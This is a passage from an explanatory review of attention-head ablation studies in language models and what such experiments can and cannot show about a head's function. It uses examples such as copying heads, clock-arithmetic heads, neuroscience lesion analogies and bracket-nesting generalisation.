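| Intervention effect | Changing the head's output changes performance on copying, on new prompts and by more than in matched controls |
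| Specific causal contribution | The effect is larger for copying than for other tasks |
| Mechanistic role | Further experiments show what the head computes and how later parts of the network use it |

By these standards, removing the five heads from GPT-2 small has an effect, but it is uncertain whether those heads contribute specifically to copying. The stronger result in DistilGPT2 is evidence that the heads removed from that model do, though neither result shows what the heads compute.

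A head can meet several of these standards and still not have the role researchers assign it. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examined heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers about clock times by 1.875 nats, but changed it by at most 0.486 nats for other kinds of question. A simple classifier could usually identify the kind of question from the selected heads' outputs. Restoring the leading head's original output at the prompt positions repaired 82 per cent of the damage.

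To test whether these results meant that the head signals whether to add or subtract, Quirke copied its output from a question about adding times into one about subtracting them. This raised the score of the answer to the addition question by 1.209 nats. Copying the output from a question with the same operation as the target raised the corresponding score by 1.338 nats. The head was therefore passing on something about the context in general rather than the specific instruction to add.

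Quirke reports eight heads or sets of heads that could repair damage in the prompt, but none of them transferred an operation cleanly to another question. Some head may still carry such an instruction. The method transferred a known task signal into a prompt that left the task open, but the same signal could not override an explicit instruction to do something else.

The steps of the ladder also don't follow a fixed order. Quirke tests whether a head is necessary before testing what a classifier can read from it. Huang's order is the reverse, and Huang's experiment doesn't test decodability. Removing a head may harm performance even if a simple classifier finds nothing in the head's output, and a classifier may find information that the model never uses. It is therefore safer to treat necessity and decodability as separate kinds of evidence than to assume that a stronger claim includes all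 the weaker ones.

### Lesions in brains, models and microprocessors

Neuroscientists face similar problems when they infer the function of a brain region from the effects of damage to it. Suppose a patient with damage to one region can read but not name objects. The region may be specialised for naming, or naming may be harder than reading and suffer first from any damage. A second patient, with damage elsewhere, who can name objects but not read would count against the explanation based on difficulty, because naming cannot be both harder and easier than reading. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation.

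Huang's specificity test checks only whether one set of heads matters more for copying than for the sums. A double dissociation would also require a second set that matters more for the sums, which would be hard to find in a model that cannot do them.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts, and tests both by having the model repeat, translate or find synonyms for words in a list. In two Llama models, removing the token heads left the tasks that depend on meaning largely intact, and removing the concept heads left verbatim copying largely intact. The separation was less clear in other models. Removing the concept heads also made OLMo-2-7B worse at copying nonsense tokens, and removing the token heads also made Pythia-6.9B worse at translating words and finding synonyms and antonyms.

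A set of heads may also look specific to a function when it is only specific to one way of testing that function. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for heads whose removal makes a model's language resemble that of people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The search used two tasks, one about the Cinderella story and one about making a sandwich. Of the 18 sets of heads compared, each found on one of the tasks, only one produced the intended impairment on both. The sets for the two tasks often shared heads, but removing only the shared heads never produced the impairment on either task.

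Even a clear dissociation can be misleading. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles. They removed one transistor at a time and checked which of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) the processor could still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game.

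These transistors perform basic operations, such as helping to add two numbers, which happened to be essential for one game and not the others. A researcher who did not know how the processor works might have called one of them a Donkey Kong transistor. If one transistor is necessary only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders, they form a double dissociation, even though neither is specialised for a game. Testing more games would probably show that many of the transistors are not specific to one game. Similarly, testing a head on more tasks makes researchers less likely to mistake a general function for a specific one.

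The analogy with brain injury has limits, because researchers can control head removal far more precisely. They can remove exactly one head, restore it, and repeat the experiment on the same network with a different replacement value. But in both brains and networks, as Parodi and colleagues point out, damage to one part can spread to others and make a function look more localised than it is.

### Head removal as a first step

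These objections concern the conclusions researchers draw from removing heads. Removal is still a useful first step because it is a causal test, as Kadem and Zheng stress, and takes little compute. Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small, including both tasks and all the controls, took 199 seconds on an ordinary CPU.

Quirke used removal to decide which heads to examine more closely. For 13 of 18 combinations of model and question type, Quirke found a set of five heads whose removal mainly harmed that type. Quirke describes these heads as causal targets for further experiments and does not assign them a function on this evidence. *Thinking Sparks!* defends zero ablation on similar grounds, as a deliberately severe test of switching off a group of heads completely. A large loss is then evidence that the model needs the group's output, but it does not measure how much information the group provides.

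### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether findings about heads can predict what a model will do with a new kind of input. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules gave the right answer for every training example. A model could check only that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or also that they were properly nested, as in "(())". Strings such as "))((", which the models never saw in training, distinguish the rules because the numbers are equal but the nesting is wrong.

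Some heads attended differently to places where more brackets had closed than opened, which is where the nesting fails. Li and colleagues identified these heads using only the familiar kind of string, and predicted that a model with at least one of them would apply the nesting rule to the new strings. One-layer models never learned that rule, so the main test covers the 180 models with two or three layers. Of the models predicted to follow the rule, 96 per cent did, and these made up 68 per cent of all the models that followed it.

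The number of layers and the training settings also helped to predict the rule. They predicted it better than the heads did when Li and colleagues chose the test models at random. When the test models had a combination of settings absent from the data used to fit the predictor, predictions from the settings were close to chance, but the heads still helped to predict the rule.

Li and colleagues then gave every head uniform attention. Accuracy on the familiar strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, but the effects on the new strings were substantial. The two effects had a correlation of 0.24 across models, so heads that seem redundant on one kind of input may be important on another. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backups that work on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

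The effect of flattening attention on the new strings depended on the kind of head. Some heads consistently attended to the places where the nesting fails, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less often after flattening. Other heads attended to those places only if the string also ended in such a place. Models with these heads were more likely to follow the rule, yet flattening their attention made them follow it even more often. Replacing the attention patterns with their averages, or flattening one head at a time, gave similar results.

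The researchers found this surprising result when they classified the heads by their attention on the new strings. When they instead used attention on familiar strings, as they had for the main prediction, flattening either kind of head tended to reduce use of the nesting rule. About a quarter of the second kind of head attended differently on the new strings, which may explain part of the difference.

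In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions. Heads that attended to the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", helped predict which grammatical rule a model would apply to new kinds of sentence. Removing their attention patterns made almost no difference to the models' choice of rule. A head can therefore help predict a model's behaviour even if removing it has little effect.

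Huang split the copying prompts into two halves, but both came from the same generator. Testing on the second half therefore guards against a lucky choice of heads but does not show whether the same heads would matter for copying in ordinary text.
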